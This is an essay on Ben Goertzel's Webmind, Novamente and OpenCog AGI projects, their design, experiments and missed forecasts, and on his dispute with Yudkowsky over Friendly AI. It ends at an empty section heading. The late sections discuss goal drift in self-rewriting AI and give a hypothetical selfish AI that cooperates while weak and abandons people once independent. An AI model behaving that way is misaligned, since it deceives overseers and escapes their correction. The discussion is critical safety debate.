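# Ben Goertzel's Novamente and OpenCog projects and their unmet forecasts of human-level AI

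## Webmind's collapse and the start of Novamente, 1997–2002

Ben Goertzel (born 1966) is an American computer scientist, trained as a mathematician, who has led attempts to build human-level artificial intelligence since 1997. He now heads SingularityNET, which combines AI with blockchain technology. His work has moved from the Webmind AI Engine to the Novamente Cognition Engine, then to OpenCog and OpenCog Hyperon. At each stage Goertzel gave dates by which his team could reach human-level AI, often within ten years. His systems have missed the dates that have passed.

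The goal is now called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and reason across the range of tasks a human can. In 2001 Goertzel still called it "real AI". The newer term appeared a year later in the title of a book that he and his colleague Cassio Pennachin were editing, *Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*. One of its chapters was *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2002).

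Goertzel and Yudkowsky both expected AGI to bring on the Singularity, the point at which machines surpass human intelligence and change becomes too fast for people to foresee. They expected to get there with a seed AI, a program built to improve its own design repeatedly. If the improvements compound fast enough, the result is a hard takeoff, a very fast rise from roughly human to far superhuman intelligence. In *Webmind*, an overview of his first large design, Goertzel (2001) guessed that this rise would take a few years rather than minutes. Yudkowsky also had an early date in mind for AGI. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) set 2010 as the target for his own project and said he would prefer 2005.

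### A mind made of agents

Webmind grew out of the psynet model, a theory of mind that Goertzel had developed in four academic books. The model describes a mind as a population of small, partly independent agents that recognise patterns in the world and in one another, and that create, alter and delete other agents. In *The Emergence of Global Web Intelligence*, an essay from about 1996, Goertzel preferred to call them "magicians" because they transform each other instead of merely exchanging messages. Magicians A and B might together produce C, while B and C produce A, and so on around the group. Each magician soon disappears, but the others recreate it, so the group survives. In this theory, thoughts, memories and the sense of self are self-sustaining groups of this kind.

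The software represented the population as a network of nodes and links, with about a hundred types of node and a dozen types of link. A node might represent a concept, a goal or a procedure, and a link might record that two things are similar or that one is a kind of the other. Activation spread along the links much as in a neural network. Each node got processor time according to a formula that combined its activation with its recent usefulness. Some agents wandered between nodes, compared two nodes' existing links, and built new ones. Other processes merged or split nodes to make new concepts, which the reasoning agents then evaluated.

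In this scheme, reasoning compensated for a finite memory, which cannot keep every observation. A mind may remember that birds fly long after it has forgotten the individual birds it saw. If it also knows that flying objects can fall, it can conclude that birds can fall, even if it doesn't remember seeing one fall.

The system also had to learn procedures, which Goertzel called schemas. It would randomly assemble candidates from pieces that had served similar goals before, cross and mutate the better ones, and use inference to estimate how well each would work. Schema learning took so much computing power that Goertzel planned to run it on idle PCs across the Internet.

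Goertzel readily said that many of these techniques already existed. He was betting on their combination, and expected most of the intelligence to lie in how the agents used their relationships with one another. He also argued that the best way to build one mental ability in isolation is often very different from the best way to build it inside a whole mind. If he was right, people can learn little about whether the design works by testing its parts separately, and have to run the whole system to find out.

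### From first code to version 0.5

Goertzel had made one earlier attempt, a 1994 prototype in the programming language Haskell that did little except use up the computer's memory. *Webmind's Digital Environment*, a manuscript he wrote with his father, Ted, describes his experiments with supercomputers, which he found either too rigid or too awkward to program. By the mid-1990s, networks of ordinary PCs were outperforming them. He chose such networks and Java, a language suited to the Internet.

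The "magicians" essay made the earliest dated promise, a public prototype on Goertzel's website in mid-1997. In April of that year, he started coding the version that the company would build on. Most of what is known about the next four years comes from *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (Goertzel 2001), a long and unusually frank essay that he finished a week after the company closed.

In early 1998 the company received enough seed money for a few months. To keep the company going, the founders set out to predict financial markets from the news, using parts of the unfinished engine. In the trade press, Rogers described Webmind as a way for financial firms to bring text into quantitative analysis, and repeated the company's larger promise of a "World Wide Brain". The company, originally named Intelligenesis, then announced that Andy Siciliano would become chief executive (Intelligenesis,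 1999). Siciliano had run foreign exchange at the bank UBS and brought investment with him.

Real intelligence was already taking longer than Goertzel had first projected. Early experiments showed that spreading the system over many machines would be a large job, and that a really smart system would need billions of agents rather than a small assembly. So in 1999 the team shifted its effort from the framework in which agents interacted to the agents themselves, and divided the engine into modules for reasoning, language, evolutionary learning, and goals and feelings. Pei Wang, the first paid employee, supplied much of the logic from his own reasoning system. As the modules began to work together, even the business staff were very optimistic. Goertzel recalled the mood as "Real intelligence was just around the corner!"

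As the agents grew more complex, they strained the code until the team decided to rewrite the core from scratch. Goertzel gave the job to the Brazilian office, led by Pennachin, whom he had hired through an online job advertisement when Pennachin was 21. The rewrite lasted from autumn 1999 into early 2000.

Language was the next obstacle. The team had hoped the engine would learn English by extracting patterns from texts, but this worked badly. Hand-written grammatical rules worked better, but Goertzel considered them a partial solution because he thought a mind must be able to revise what its makers build into it. This led to "Baby Webmind", a plan to teach the engine through a chat window and reward buttons while it manipulated files and directories. The team conjectured that it would understand "moving to a new house" by analogy with moving a file from one directory to another. They had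 not got this part working when the company closed.

By late 2000 Goertzel considered Webmind's design final and the engineering basically done, and saw teaching the system as the next step. Version 0.5, at the start of 2001, was the first to run all the modules together across many machines, with millions of nodes and billions of links.

Hundreds of parameters governed the system, from how speculative its inferences should be to how its machines exchanged data, and they interacted in ways that made tuning very difficult. The engine was also hundreds of times too slow to be taught seriously. These problems made each other worse, because finding good settings requires many experiments and each one ran slowly. According to the overview, the engineers were also tuning and debugging at the same time, so a bad result might come from a bad parameter value or a mistake in the code.

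The remedy was to recode the most critical parts of the system's thought process, which one of the Brazilian engineers did in about 5,000 lines of C. The existing system had more than 750,000 lines of Java. Goertzel maintained that most of the Java was still useful as infrastructure and that only years of research had shown which 5,000 lines to write. Both claims may be true, but the new core had only just been written when the money ran out, and he reported only that it was fast and easy to tune, not that it had learned anything.

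### The bankruptcy and Goertzel's explanation

At its peak, Webmind Inc. employed 130 people, about 45 of them on the AI. It closed on 2 April 2001. An overseas media company had pulled out of a multimillion-dollar investment at the last minute, after eight months of negotiation during the technology crash, and a replacement round then fell through. In its statement, the company said that the AI Engine had been due for completion in mid-2002 and would display "true human-level intelligence" when complete.

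In his own overview from the same month, Goertzel was more modest about the first version, which he expected to be significantly stupider than humans overall. He thought his team could finish it in 9 to 24 months if somebody funded the work. *The Webmind AI Engine* (Goertzel, 2001), another version of the text, gives 18 to 24 months. A version competitive with humans might follow within a couple of years of the first release, which would put it at roughly 2004 or 2005, and a dramatically smarter one within a few more years. At the end of April, in *RE: How to help create a singularity* (Goertzel, 2001), he estimated that turning the existing engine into a real AI would take one to three years, this time with a team of 15 to 30.

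These forecasts were explicitly conditional on money or staff that the project did not have, so their failure alone proves little. But the company had investors and a growing staff in 1999, so a lack of resources does not excuse that year's optimism. It also does not excuse the boldest dated forecast in the overview, a bet that within ten years at most, by 2011, the traditional economy would be dead, replaced by one in which AI systems negotiate directly on behalf of producers and consumers.

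Goertzel attributed much of Webmind's failure to bad luck, but said it would be a cop-out to blame everything on luck. He also blamed weak marketing and the lack of an attractive product that could have paid for the research. The company had been slow to charge customers for the months of help they needed with its software. He regretted hiring isolated people all over the world instead of building a few local teams. Above all, because research is inherently inefficient and nobody can run it like a sales department, he wished for five years of guaranteed funding, which makers of new computer chips sometimes get.

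Goertzel's account explains the bankruptcy persuasively. Slow research need not kill a company, and he pointed to Cyc, a project that still had funding after encoding common-sense knowledge since 1984 with, in his opinion, little to show for it. His account is less persuasive about why Webmind had not built a thinking machine. He described the engine as "¾" finished and compared his team to rocket engineers whose backers leave just before the nosecone goes on. The engineers in his parable consider it "no big deal" that they also have to rework the ignition system to avoid explosions.

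The three-quarters figure may be fair as a measure of code, since most of what was planned had been written. But in the theory, intelligence came from the interaction of the parts, and Goertzel concedes in his overview that, for reasons of efficiency, the team had been unable to test all of its AI processes in realistic situations or in interesting combinations. The engine was supposed to become intelligent by learning from a teacher, but it had never been fast enough for anyone to teach it. Nobody could therefore know how much of the problem remained. More money would have paid for the experiments but would not have guaranteed their result.

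Goertzel anticipated the complaint about parameters and admitted that it was "a bit of a worry". He answered that settings that suited a module on its own had generally proved at least acceptable in the whole system, so engineers could tune the modules separately and adjust from there. This is reasonable engineering practice, but it is in tension with his argument that a component built to work alone differs greatly from one built for an integrated mind. His answer also relied on experience with a system that was too slow to tune properly.

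### Starting again as Novamente

Some of the staff carried on without pay. In June 2001 Goertzel sought investors for a new firm that would apply Webmind's technology to gene and protein data (Goertzel, 2001, *Cognitive Bioscience*). But the main successor was Novamente. On 28 February 2002 he advertised for people to join the project in a post to SL4, a mailing list about the Singularity. Yudkowsky later became his most persistent critic there.

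*New Novamente team members sought* (Goertzel, 2002) described a team of eight: two in Albuquerque, one in New York and the rest in Brazil. They divided their time between real AI and data-mining products that might bring in income. They had a 300-page unpublished design manuscript and a new C++ program that was about 20% complete. Goertzel conceded that the program could do some interesting data mining but not much that resembled real AI. Newcomers would have to sign a nondisclosure agreement, read for a couple of months and work for shares instead of a salary.

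The 20% is the best available check on the "¾" of ten months earlier, although the two figures refer to different systems and cannot simply be subtracted. In April 2001 Goertzel thought he could almost surely make the old architecture efficient gradually, without abandoning its framework or rewriting all the code. By February 2002 he was crediting his progress to rethinking the whole approach from scratch. The changes went beyond speed and affected how the system related factual knowledge to knowledge of procedures. The extent of the redesign suggests that Webmind had lacked more than a final component.

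He told the list that the finished system would be a seed AI capable of starting a hard takeoff. He expected the current team to finish implementing and testing it in three to five years, between early 2005 and early 2007. With another five to ten excellent people, it might take one or two years. He no longer wanted a team of 45, which in retrospect had been too big.

These figures are estimates for completing software that Goertzel believed would be a seed AI, not for reaching human-level intelligence or the Singularity. Under the Webmind plan, a completed engine would still be an infant that had to be taught, and the SL4 message includes no timetable for teaching Novamente. Unlike the April 2001 estimates, the longer estimate was not conditional on funding. It assumed a team of the eight people already at work, who would spend part of their time on data mining.

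## The Novamente and OpenCog design and the ten-year forecasts, 2002–2016

The longer of Goertzel's 2002 estimates gave his existing team three to five years to finish Novamente, and those five years ended in February 2007. At about that time, Goertzel (2007) put the system at perhaps 40% complete, up from roughly 20% five years earlier. Novamente had been a spare-time project since 2001, and three people had only recently begun working on it full time. He thought Novamente could reach AGI in another five years.

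That rate of progress did not support a five-year forecast. Goertzel's confidence rested on the design, which he had worked out in great detail. Much of it went into OpenCog, the open-source framework of 2008.

### One memory and several ways of thinking

Like Webmind, this design stores its knowledge in a network of nodes and links, both called atoms, and the network is called the AtomSpace. Links can point to other links, which lets the system store a statement about another statement, such as Anna's doubt that Bob smokes. A link from a small program to a goal records how likely the program is to achieve it.

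Atoms carry two kinds of value. The truth value consists of a strength, which is an estimated probability, and a confidence, which reflects how much evidence supports the estimate. A coin that came up heads in two of four throws has the same strength as one that did so in 2,000 of 4,000, but a much lower confidence. The attention value records how urgent the atom currently is and how much it is worth keeping in memory.

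Several processes take turns reading and changing this network. Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) infer new links from existing ones. MOSES, the subject of Moshe Looks's 2006 doctoral thesis, searches for procedures. It scores a batch of small programs on a task, builds a statistical model of the features that the best ones share, and uses the model to generate the next batch. The model is supposed to help MOSES avoid many of the useless combinations that ordinary simulated evolution produces by recombining good programs more or less at random. Economic Attention Networks (ECAN) determine which atoms get processor time and which ones the system forgets.

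In each of these searches, the number of possible inferences or programs multiplies with every step. Goertzel's answer to this problem was cognitive synergy, in which a process that got stuck would convert its problem into a form that another process could work on.

Suppose a virtual dog is learning to fetch, and MOSES keeps producing programs that make it wander around the garden. PLN might infer from earlier games that people reward the dog when it touches what they have just thrown. MOSES could then discard every program that makes the dog ignore the ball. *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (Goertzel, 2017) later formalized this idea mathematically by defining "stuckness" and calling processes synergetic if they can help one another get unstuck.

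### A single step of reasoning

PLN began as an attempt to keep the best features of the reasoning system Pei Wang had brought to Webmind while making it consistent with probability theory. Its simplest rule is deduction: if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C with some probability.

Let A be the things on a certain roof, B birds and C things that fly. Of the things on the roof, 80% are birds, and 90% of birds fly. Birds make up 20% of everything in the system's surroundings, and flying things make up 30%. The standard formula, as Goertzel (2024), in *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence*, gives it, is:

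s(AC) = s(AB)·s(BC) + (1 − s(AB))·(s(C) − s(B)·s(BC)) / (1 − s(B))

The birds on the roof contribute 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The other 20% of things on the roof are not birds, but some of them may also fly. To estimate how many, PLN subtracts the flying birds (0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18) from all flying things (0.3). That leaves 0.12, spread over the 0.8 of the surroundings that are not birds, so 15% of non-birds fly. The non-birds on the roof therefore add 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03, and the answer is 0.75.

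The formula assumes independence, meaning that birds on this roof fly as often as birds in general, and non-birds on it fly as often as other non-birds. If the roof belongs to a henhouse, the answer is badly wrong. If the things on the roof make up no more than 2.5% of the surroundings, the premises are consistent with any answer from 0 to 1. Goertzel accepts that the assumption is crude, but points out that other probabilistic methods rely on similar ones. PLN offers an alternative formula, based on picturing concepts as circles in a space of features, which gives 0.72 with these numbers.

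The system also has to estimate the 20% and the 30%, and such figures depend on context. In Goertzel's example, "cat" is a more probable term than "hydrogen atom" in everyday life but far less probable in cosmic physics. He expects a mind to infer most of these figures instead of observing them, so one uncertain conclusion is used to reach the next. If flying things made up 60% of the surroundings instead of 30%, the answer for the roof would rise from 0.75 to about 0.83.

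This is tolerable in a single inference step but becomes a problem in a long chain. In one simplified version of PLN, the confidence of a conclusion is the product of the confidences of its premises, so ten premises at 0.9 each leave about 0.35. Choosing the steps is harder still, because with 100 usable premises at every step there are ten billion possible five-step chains, and nearly all of them lead to no useful conclusion.

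In the book *Probabilistic Logic Networks*, Goertzel, Iklé and colleagues (2008) required PLN to handle inferences with at least billions of premises. They believed that it met their requirements "adequately well", but described its practical use as still at an early stage.

### Attention as money

ECAN was supposed to choose the steps. *Economic Attention Networks*, by Ikle', Pitt and colleagues, describes a small economy with two currencies. Short-term importance gets an atom processor time, and long-term importance keeps it in memory. When an atom is useful to PLN or another process, a central bank pays it a wage in both currencies. The bank also collects rent from important atoms. Unless the bank deliberately creates inflation or deflation, the total of each currency stays fixed, so an atom can gain importance only if others lose it.

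Atoms also pass some of their currency to other atoms that tend to be important at the same time. The atoms with the most short-term importance make up the attentional focus, a kind of working memory. PLN gives these atoms priority when choosing its next premise, and ECAN rewards them if the inference turns out to be useful. For example, after "bird" proves useful, PLN becomes more likely to use "wing" and "nest" in the next step.

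The same mechanism could work as a memory that recalls a whole pattern from a damaged copy. In early experiments, Ikle’ and colleagues found that it could store about as many memories as a Hopfield net, a classic neural network for such recall, but only if they tuned it so that each memory fitted into the attentional focus. Tuning had been a problem for Webmind too, and OpenCog still needed it even when one component ran by itself.

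### Did the components help one another?

If the cognitive synergy hypothesis is true, the combined system should solve problems that its processes cannot solve separately with the same computing power, and its advantage should grow as the problems get larger. Researchers can test this by switching one process off and comparing the results.

Harrigan, Goertzel and colleagues tried this with PLN and ECAN in *Guiding Probabilistic Logical Inference with Nonlinear Dynamical Attention Allocation* (2014), using two standard problems from work on Markov Logic Networks, a rival way of combining logic with probability. One is a tiny puzzle about smoking, friendship and cancer. PLN put the probability of cancer at 0.62 for Edward, 0.50 for Anna, and 0.45 for both Bob and Frank. The rival method gave 0.75, 0.65, 0.50 and 0.45 respectively. The order is nearly the same, but the figures for Edward and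 Anna differ by more than 0.1.

The other problem is to sort research papers into categories by their authors and citations. The full version has 430,000 pieces of evidence, and a reduced one has 1,000. Human raters agree with one another 72% of the time, and both simple statistics and Markov Logic Networks reach about 66%. Harrigan and colleagues wrote that PLN handled both problems adequately, but they published no PLN score for this one. They reported that ECAN did not help PLN much on either problem, and called their results "more educational than successful". They suspected that ECAN would help on problems with a lot of irrelevant information.

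In *Controlling combinatorial explosion in inference via synergy with nonlinear-dynamical attention allocation*, Goertzel, Belachew and colleagues (2016) tested this by adding random smokers, each with five random acquaintances, to the smoking puzzle. They then asked PLN the original questions. PLN chose its starting points by their importance, and a conclusion gained importance if it was surprising. For example, "Bob smokes" is surprising if Bob is much more likely to smoke than the average person in the network.

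This time ECAN helped a great deal. Averaged over 100 runs, the time PLN took hardly grew with the number of strangers, apart from an initial rise and some erratic variation. Without ECAN, PLN failed to reach the right conclusions once there was appreciable noise, because it spent its time on random possibilities.

The experiment is good evidence that ECAN can filter out irrelevant facts in a toy problem, but much weaker evidence for the larger hypothesis. The team chose a problem on which they expected ECAN to help, and they changed ECAN during the work. They capped the attentional focus at 30 atoms, because it had sometimes grown so large that it included too much noise, and they rebalanced rent and wages. They compared ECAN only with an unguided search, and a much simpler rule, such as starting with the people named in the question, might have done as well. They also did not test ECAN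 with the feedback from PLN switched off, so the results do not show whether the two processes helped each other or ECAN alone helped PLN.

Goertzel and colleagues acknowledged that confirming the general claim would take more work. No comparable test of the whole design, including MOSES, appears to exist. Goertzel and Gino Yu, who led the Hong Kong university projects that paid for much of OpenCog's development, wrote in *From here to AGI* that architectures of this kind "remain partially implemented and inadequately tested".

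### Clients, pets and robots

Parts of the software earned money. Novamente LLC built text-analysis tools for US Army intelligence, and its sister company Biomind sold gene-analysis software to the National Institutes of Health and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In his CV, Goertzel credits Biomind with finding a genetic cause of Parkinson's disease and the genetic basis of chronic fatigue syndrome. These are large claims for data mining, which can find patterns in gene data but cannot by itself show that the genes cause the disease.

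Goertzel did not regard this work as progress towards a mind, and said in 2007 that the pieces he had sold "just really don't get to the essence". He said the customers needed fairly simple pattern mining or language analysis, and none of them wanted to pay for a system that could understand itself.

Goertzel did consider his work in virtual worlds a path to AGI. Novamente controlled a humanoid figure in a simulation built on a video game engine, and a human teacher controlled another. By early 2007 the lessons consisted mostly of playing fetch and testing whether the AI remembered that a hidden object still existed, a skill babies learn in their first year or two. Goertzel called the simulation a bit buggy and the figure's walk awkward, and he published no success rates.

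The company then made virtual dogs for the Electric Sheep Company, a developer of virtual worlds. It also made PetBrain, a program for controlling animals in games. Goertzel's curriculum vitae, which includes events from 2020, still describes PetBrain's April 2010 launch in a children's game as a future event. The CV contains no figures on what the pets learned or how quickly.

In 2008 Novamente LLC and the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had co-founded, created OpenCog by extracting and cleaning up parts of the Novamente code. According to OpenCog, the first release contained the knowledge store, a scheduler, networking software and early versions of PLN, MOSES and a program for parsing English. These were components for other developers to build on, far from a finished mind. Google also paid eleven students to work on OpenCog through Summer of Code, its programme for open-source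 software.

From 2010 the work was centred in Hong Kong. Grants to Hong Kong Polytechnic University and Goertzel's companies paid for seven programmers to build game characters from 2010 to 2012, six to work on toy robots in 2013 and 2014, and seven to develop conversational agents from 2014 to 2016. The other funders Goertzel lists for his research and contracts between 2001 and 2016 include the US intelligence research agency IARPA, the US Air Force, the National Institutes of Health, a Chinese national science fund, Enhanced Education and the foundation of the financier Jeffrey Epstein. Goertzel says the foundation gave $100,000 for AGI research in 2001.

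The Hong Kong teams were about as large as the one Goertzel had thought sufficient in 2002. The comparison is a little unfair because the Hong Kong programmers had to deliver the games, toys and media software that the grants funded, although the earlier team also had commercial work.

The goal throughout was an AI that performed broadly like a young child. In 2009 Goertzel and Stephan Bugaj proposed an "AGI preschool", in which an AI would learn and take tests in a virtual or physical nursery school. A later plan with the company Hanson Robotics, *Creating Robots with Toddler-Level Intelligence*, set a first milestone for October 2013. By then OpenCog was to control one of Hanson's small humanoid robots and take an initial vocabulary test from the WPPSI, a standard intelligence test for young children. The test was an unusually good choice because psychologists know how children of each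 age perform on it. The team's 2014 and 2016 papers on PLN and ECAN contain no score from it, and Harrigan and colleagues still described childlike performance as a medium-term goal.

### "If we really try"

Goertzel's best-known forecast is a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity", meaning one that turns out well for humans. Sources date the talk to either 2006 or 2007, and 2006 is almost certainly right. The New Atlantis (2009) reported from that year's Singularity Summit that Goertzel dated the talk to 2006 and said he had seven years left. The *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links* includes a 2007 talk by him with a title that begins "Nine Years to a Positive". Ten years from 2006, nine from 2007 and seven from 2009 all end in 2016.

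The forecast depended on people "really trying", a condition too vague to check, though Goertzel did tell the 2009 audience that the project needed money and C++ programmers. If AGI had arrived by 2016, the forecast would have been right. When it didn't, he could say that nobody had tried hard enough.

He was more specific in his early 2007 article. If someone made a concerted effort to fund the field, he wrote, AGI "could quite possibly be achieved" by 2020 through computer science, about 20 years sooner than by copying the brain. He chose 2020 partly because it "has a nice ring to it". That forecast was for the whole field. For Novamente, he thought five years possible "if we got enough funding and everything went right", a best case that reveals little about what he expected. Before giving these dates, he warned that it is much easier to predict what will happen than when, and observed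 that Microsoft couldn't tell how long the next version of Windows would take.

He also argued that a crash programme like the Manhattan Project could produce general AI. Futurismic's *The AI Manhattan Project* gave his estimate as less than a decade, and the claim also circulates with a figure of five years. He never got a programme on that scale, so neither estimate has been tested.

In 2014 Goertzel published *Ten Years to the Singularity If We Really Really Try*. Taken literally, the title moves the deadline from 2016 to 2024, but it is weak evidence that he had recalculated the date, because the book is a collection of essays and its title closely follows that of the old talk.

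The roadmap that OpenCog drew up for 2011 to 2023 is a better test of his judgement, because it has intermediate goals:

| Years | Stage | What the system would do |
|---|---|---|
| 2011–2012 | Virtual agent with "toddler-level" intelligence | Discuss its surroundings in simple English |
| 2013–2014 | Complete, integrated "proto-AGI" mind | Control robots and answer questions from a large store of knowledge |
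| 2015–2016 | Advanced learning and reasoning | Combine research papers with experimental data and begin proving theorems |
| 2017–2018 | "AGI Experts" | Run a small molecular biology laboratory on its own |
| 2019–2021 | "Full-On Human Level AGI" | Unite the experts in one mind and learn to program |
| 2021–2023 | Advanced self-improvement | Make larger improvements to its own code |

The conditions on this schedule were different. The planners had already postponed some tasks because they were short of staff, and they said extra money might speed up the work. They did warn that a project with so many funders could fall behind. But their main condition was that the design be at least approximately correct, and they accepted that the timeline might grow substantially if the ideas were badly wrong or incomplete. A large miss is therefore much stronger evidence against the design, or against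 their ability to estimate the work, than a miss on the "if we really try" forecast.

The early stages were already proving difficult. The planners had stressed that the toddler-level agent would not live in a "Blocks World", the kind of toy scene AI researchers had used to test programs since around 1970. Yet OpenCog's *Roadmap*, a more detailed plan on the project's wiki, set an internal milestone for 15 July 2011 at which a single avatar would learn from a human player about a simplistic world of blocks. This was a sensible place to start, but it left at most 18 months to reach the toddler level. Five years later, when the schedule called for robots working outside the laboratory and the first attempts at mathematical proof, Goertzel and his colleagues were presenting a version of the smoking puzzle that added strangers.

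## The dispute with Yudkowsky over Novamente, 2000–2012

Long before OpenCog fell behind its roadmap, Yudkowsky had told Goertzel that Novamente was the wrong kind of design for a mind. He also wrote in January 2005 that "we all die" if Novamente ever succeeded.

This fear stemmed from the problem of Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's term for an AI whose goals stay beneficial to humans even as it rewrites itself. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) ruled out any solution that depends on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because the solution would fail once the AI outgrew them.

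Yudkowsky and Goertzel disagreed about how fast a self-improving AI would become superhuman, whether its goals would survive the changes it made to itself, and whether Novamente could become intelligent at all. Novamente never became capable enough to redesign itself, so its later history is evidence only on the third question.

### Speed and drift

In October 2000 Yudkowsky wrote that Goertzel seemed to imagine an AI that grew more intelligent slowly and still operated within a human economy. He hoped to persuade Goertzel that a very fast rise in intelligence was more likely, or at least that it made sense to "overdesign" for one. Goertzel could accept the second point even if he thought a fast rise was unlikely, since it can make sense to prepare for an improbable event.

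Goertzel partly agreed with Yudkowsky. In the essay *Thoughts on AI Morality*, Goertzel (2002) called a hard takeoff plausible and argued that this alone made the morality of AI more urgent. He noted that believers' estimates of how long it would take ranged from minutes to years.

Yudkowsky had also asked how Novamente would handle goals. Goertzel (2002) replied on SL4 in *Novamente goal system* with a draft section of his team's book. In Yudkowsky's scheme, friendliness sits at the top of a goal hierarchy, and the AI pursues other goals only as far as it believes they serve friendliness. Novamente had no built-in hierarchy, but Goertzel thought the right settings could approximate one. The programmers would constantly feed activation to a node called MaximizeFriendliness and encourage links that made other goals special cases of it. With such a link, the system might treat keeping a user's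 files safe as one way of being friendly.

Goertzel doubted that this arrangement would last. The AI might make a small mistake while rewriting itself, become slightly worse at judging what is friendly, and then plan its next rewrite with that impaired judgement. If each rewrite lost 1% of the original meaning and nothing corrected the losses, about 37% would remain after 100 rewrites. Forbidding the AI to change its idea of friendliness would not help much, because the meaning of a node in Novamente depends on its relations to a huge number of other nodes. Those relations could change, and the meaning with them, even if the node itself stayed the same.

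He tentatively proposed keeping the AI in constant contact with friendly humans. People who often talk to one another tend to keep their concepts aligned, and he hoped that an AI living among them would do the same. Outside correction is the right way to handle errors that accumulate, but it would be weakest in a hard takeoff, when the AI might rewrite itself many times between conversations. It also works only while the AI still cares what humans mean.

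The argument resumed in May, when Goertzel compared goal systems to the weather, whose stability nobody can predict from first principles. He suspected that the real study of goal systems would have to wait for AIs about as intelligent as chimpanzees. Yudkowsky replied that a mind improving itself makes choices, and that anyone who pictures the process as random drift will overlook whatever keeps it on course.

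In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky had wanted an AI to be sensitive to what its programmers intended. Such an AI would treat a flaw in its idea of friendliness as a mistake to correct, so the losses need not accumulate. This is a good answer in principle, but it describes how a successful design would behave without explaining how to build one. Yudkowsky himself stressed that designers would have to create the intelligence that made those choices.

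Goertzel went further in *Thoughts on AI Morality*, calling Yudkowsky's hierarchy "intrinsically unworkable". He believed that abstract concepts tend to control concrete ones in any mind. "Be good to humans" is fairly concrete, so he expected a self-modifying AI to overturn any value system that had it at the top. He preferred to put abstract values there, such as creating new patterns and keeping a diverse set of them, because programmers could define these mathematically. Novamente's PleasureNode, its rough equivalent of the brain's pleasure signals, responded to them automatically.

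Concern for life and for the happiness of others would have to come from training. A teacher would raise the node's pleasure directly whenever the system was around happy people. Novamente could not yet recognise a happy person, and Goertzel had put off the necessary work on perception for at least a couple of years. He thought the taught values had "at least a prayer of survival".

Even if Goertzel was right about which values last, those values are not necessarily safe. An AI that still valued new patterns but no longer cared about humans would have failed in just the way Yudkowsky feared. Goertzel himself warned that a system might become superhuman without ever learning to tell whether a human is happy.

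Yudkowsky (2002), in *Ben's Thoughts on AI Morality*, objected that goals usually concern moderately abstract categories, often the most abstract ones that people can still picture. People can easily picture a chair, for example, but not furniture in general. He thought friendliness could be a category of this kind. Even if it were highly abstract, he saw "no great difficulty" in stabilising it if programmers tied it to concrete categories and kept giving feedback, perhaps just by pressing a yes/no button.

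In the spring of 2002, Goertzel was more pessimistic than Yudkowsky about keeping an AI friendly. Yudkowsky later became much more alarmed, and in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* he criticized his 2001 self for noticing the problem without saying "Stop".

### Could Novamente work?

The two men argued about feasibility while Goertzel was editing *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* for his book. In that paper, Yudkowsky had called semantic nets, which are node-and-link networks like Novamente's, "poisonous to AI research".

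Yudkowsky explained his objection to Novamente in a long message on 4 May 2002. He argued that when a person imagines a cat, a cat-shaped pattern of activity appears in the visual cortex, and that human thought is built from such images and from more abstract ones that work in much the same way. Novamente would instead activate propositions containing a symbol for "cat". Goertzel wanted the system to invent concepts by combining the contents of old ones, but Yudkowsky thought that Novamente's concepts had no contents to combine. Goertzel answered that some abstract thought needs no imagery, and that visual thinking helps far more with calculus than with abstract algebra.

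They also disagreed about what a young AI could learn from. Goertzel wanted to start with the financial and biological databases on the Internet and move on to texts about the same subjects. Yudkowsky, whose verdict on Novamente was "you're doing everything wrong", believed the Internet offered a learner no path from simple concepts to complex ones. He regarded trading and gene data as separate environments, and thought learning from experience in any environment required specialised machinery.

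Novamente's failure to reach AGI is consistent with that verdict but doesn't confirm the reasons for it, since a shortage of staff or computing power could have produced the same result. Yudkowsky's own theory didn't produce a working mind either. Later events supported Goertzel's position on learning from the Internet, as large language models acquired broad abilities from online text with few components designed for particular subjects. But they don't vindicate Novamente, because they learn by adjusting the weights of a neural network instead of building logical links, and they start with language, which Goertzel wanted to leave until later.

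Each man took the other's work seriously. In an endorsement at the front of *Creating Friendly AI*, Goertzel called it "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years". In his essay on morality, he credited Yudkowsky with stimulating and "respectful disagreement". Yudkowsky had read the Novamente manuscript closely enough to trace one of Goertzel's intuitions about values to its diagrams.

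### Intuition against formal theory

On a separate mailing list about AGI, Yudkowsky complained that he could not refute a design based on intuition. Whenever he found a flaw, the designer could say that a future feature would fix it. He preferred to argue about AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that would need unlimited computing power. AIXI is completely specified, so he could prove that a claim about it was wrong.

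Yudkowsky therefore asked Goertzel whether he would admit that he was not ready to create a superhuman AI if shown that his plan for raising a moral AI would wipe out humanity when applied to AIXI, and that he had not spotted this. Yudkowsky said Goertzel could carry on with Novamente in the meantime. Goertzel replied that he had no time to think hard about AIXI and that his team understood Novamente far better.

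In June 2006 Yudkowsky made the same complaint to another researcher, Bill Hibbard, telling him that one can "always appeal to a 'different algorithm'" that somehow avoids the problem. Hibbard replied that Yudkowsky had not demonstrated a general problem.

Goertzel planned to learn about AI morality by raising young AIs, and he expected to find out in the process whether he needed a systematic theory. Yudkowsky answered with a story about a programmer who believes that all morality comes from rational self-interest and so builds a purely selfish AI. While the AI is weak and depends on the programmer, it cooperates because cooperation serves its interests, so every experiment appears to support the programmer's mistaken theory. Once the AI is intelligent enough to do without people, it has no reason to go on cooperating.

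This is a strong objection to relying on experiments alone, and it doesn't depend on any detail of Novamente. It shows that a silent failure is possible but, as Goertzel pointed out, not how likely one is. Yudkowsky conceded that his published writings had not shown that an AI was so unlikely to turn out moral by accident. His confidence came from what he called a vast body of unpublished theory. Goertzel couldn't examine that theory, just as Yudkowsky couldn't examine Novamente's future features.

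### The Institute and OpenCog

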